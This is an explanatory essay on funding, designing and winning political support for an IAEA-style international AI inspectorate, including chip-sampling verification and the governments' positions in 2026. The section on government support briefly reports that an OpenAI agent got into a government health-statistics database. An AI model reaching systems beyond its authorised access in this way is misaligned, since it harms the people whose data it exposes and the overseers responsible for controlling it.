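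The body would probably receive donations on top of its main income. Curl recommends that it be able to do its core work even if every donor left. He cites as a warning the World Health Organization, which gets more than 75 per cent of its budget from voluntary contributions. Some observers thought it was too slow to declare the coronavirus pandemic an emergency because it feared losing Chinese money. That claim is hard to prove, and China was a fairly small donor, but a similar suspicion, even if unproven, would harm an AI body that had to judge between American and Chinese companies.

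Rules on donations can reduce that risk. Curl cites three from Daugirdas: a project needs a minimum number of donors, no donor may supply more than a set share of a programme's budget, and the body decides in advance which conditions it will accept. The body could then accept money for inspections in general but refuse money for inspecting one rival's data centres. For the UN panel, Tucker and colleagues propose pooling contributions so that nobody can link a government's money to a particular report.

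The body would also need a way to handle members that do not pay. In 2011, during Greece's debt crisis, the physics laboratory CERN suspended the country's fees and let it stay a member. Curl wants an AI body to have enough reserves to be similarly flexible with poor members, but also penalties, such as cutting off access to model evaluations or emergency help. These penalties would hurt a country without its own AI experts but do little to the United States, which has its own institute and most of the leading companies.

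Capped dues based on national income therefore seem the safest way to fund an inspectorate. Legally required audit fees could pay for work on particular companies, and staff on loan could help in the early years. With this mix, the inspectorate could survive an American refusal to pay, though with difficulty. An American refusal to admit inspectors would be much worse, and no funding formula can prevent it.

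### Proposals for an IAEA for AI

The IAEA is the usual model for an international AI inspectorate, but people who cite it have different bodies in mind. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2025) starts with national regulation. Companies would report any training run that was larger than all earlier ones and might threaten security, which at the time meant more than 10²⁶ calculations. Independent evaluators, mainly national AI institutes, would test the resulting model for dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

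An international agency would then check whether each country's rules and regulator were good enough. A country that failed could lose the right to import advanced AI chips, which would be a much stronger penalty than any the IAEA can impose.

Checking regulators would also be far cheaper than checking data centres. If the agency reviewed 30 national regulators four times a year, at €57,000 a visit, it would spend about €7 million a year. But the agency would then depend heavily on those regulators, and its reviewers could miss serious weaknesses, as the IAEA's mild review of Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima shows. A sensible approach would probably combine reviews of regulators with some direct inspections.

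In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI abilities crossed agreed thresholds (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The proposal resembles an earlier one from Anthropic for a global body, according to *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026).

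Critics of the comparison point out that software cannot be counted like uranium. An inventory check would show that 8 kg of plutonium had been stolen, but not that someone had copied a model, because the original would still be there. The copy can cross a border over the internet in minutes. A thief can also run a finished model on rented computers, whereas uranium needs enrichment before it can be used in a bomb.

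It is also hard to tell what an AI model can do by examining it, whereas a nuclear inspector can readily measure a can of plutonium. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the Secretary-General's scientific advisers, says that even developers cannot directly verify many properties of their own models. Methods for examining a model's inner workings are not yet reliable enough to convince another party.

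Curl adds that far more organisations build AI models than nuclear weapons. He thinks that about 40 companies develop the most capable models. Rules could apply only to those models, but that might protect the companies from new competitors. This worry is fair because large developers can afford audits more easily than small ones. A threshold based on computing power would exempt most newcomers until they grew.

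### Counting chips instead of software

The best reply to these critics is that inspectors could count the chips. Advanced chips are physical objects, only a few factories can make them, and companies need thousands of them to train a leading model. The UN brief describes computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, either by controlling the movement of AI hardware or by modifying it.

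Yonadav Shavit proposed one such system in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after an AI model. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model it was training. The company would keep records of the training run, and inspectors could later check that the recorded run produced those copies. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards to stop anyone from secretly building up a large stock. The company would not have to hand its model or data to the inspectors.

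The sampling formula that nuclear inspectors use shows why this could be practical. Suppose a chip can do 400 trillion useful calculations a second, roughly what a leading chip managed in 2023. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations would take one chip about 8,000 years, so a company that wanted to finish in a year would need about 8,000 chips. If it hid the run in a data centre with 100,000 chips, inspectors who wanted a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the misused chips would have to check:

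n = 100,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/8,000)) ≈ 29 chips

If the company used only 100 chips, inspectors would have to check about 2,280, but the run would take 80 years. The largest training runs are therefore the easiest to find, which helps inspectors if those runs are also the most dangerous. Plutonium is harder to monitor because a bomb needs only a small amount, which a thief can take from a very large stock.

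The calculation assumes that the saved copies are genuine. If misused chips produced a recognisable copy only a tenth of the time, inspectors would need to check about 290 chips instead of 29. If the company could tamper with every chip, inspectors could check all 100,000 and find nothing. Companies have also already installed large numbers of chips without monitoring features. A government might suspect that the monitoring software contained a back door for spies, and China would have particular reason to worry if an American company had written it.

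The formula also covers only declared chips, just as sampling in Iraq would have covered only declared fuel. A secret data centre would need a lot of electricity and cooling, so satellites and power records could help find it. Smaller secret sites would be harder to spot, and a company could try to divide one training run among several of them.

Better training methods are a more lasting problem. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from fewer calculations, so a limit of 10²⁶ may catch every dangerous model in one year and miss some a few years later. The agency would have to lower the limit and inspect more sites, or accept that its checks covered less. Counting chips could give inspectors a list of places and training runs to ask about, which is about what the IAEA gets from a state's first declaration. But it does not show what people do with a model after training, and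 inspectors would still need testers to examine the models.

### Whether governments would join

Curl thinks political feasibility is a bigger obstacle to an AI inspectorate than money. He asks why a country would defer to one when it can set standards and write export controls with a few allies. This objection applies especially to Belfield's plan, because its threat to withhold chips would need the support of the United States and other countries that control the supply, and they would have to share a power they already have.

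Most of the evidence from 2026 supports Curl. In June the American official Jacob Helberg rejected a global framework for AI and urged governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the September call for a new body. Even the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, spoke against global control of AI in an interview with the Russian state news agency РИА Новости (*Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026).

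The day after the September call, France brought the subject to the UN Security Council. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, asked governments for safeguards, and that Amodei wanted common standards for testing models. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, answered that worries about control did not justify constraining AI with a "new global governance structure". The companies that would pay most of the fees were asking for more international oversight than their own government would accept.

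China's position is more open. It does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Support in principle commits China to little, however, and it has not shown that it would let foreign inspectors into its data centres. In July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, as Stan (2026) reports in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. The new organisation could compete with a UN body for members and dues.

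Governments may change their minds. The IAEA's members agreed to wider inspections after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, and AI incidents are already getting attention at the highest levels of government. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that, on the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. It also reports that the United States and China have made a narrow deal on AI incidents, so the American government accepts some agreements with a rival. Britain plans to seek a single set of global safety standards when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027.

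Political will and technical means also affect each other. A government is more likely to reject limits on its own companies if it cannot check whether a rival is following the same limits. Better hardware checks would weaken that objection but would not persuade a government that simply wants to stay ahead.

If an accident did persuade governments to act, they could find $125 million much faster than 180 trained inspectors. A small group of willing countries could start preparing without waiting for the United States. Fifty specialists at $200,000 each would cost $10 million a year, the same as the climate panel's budget. The specialists could test monitoring equipment in their own countries' data centres and train the first inspectors. Most of that work would still be useful if the larger body were created ten years later.
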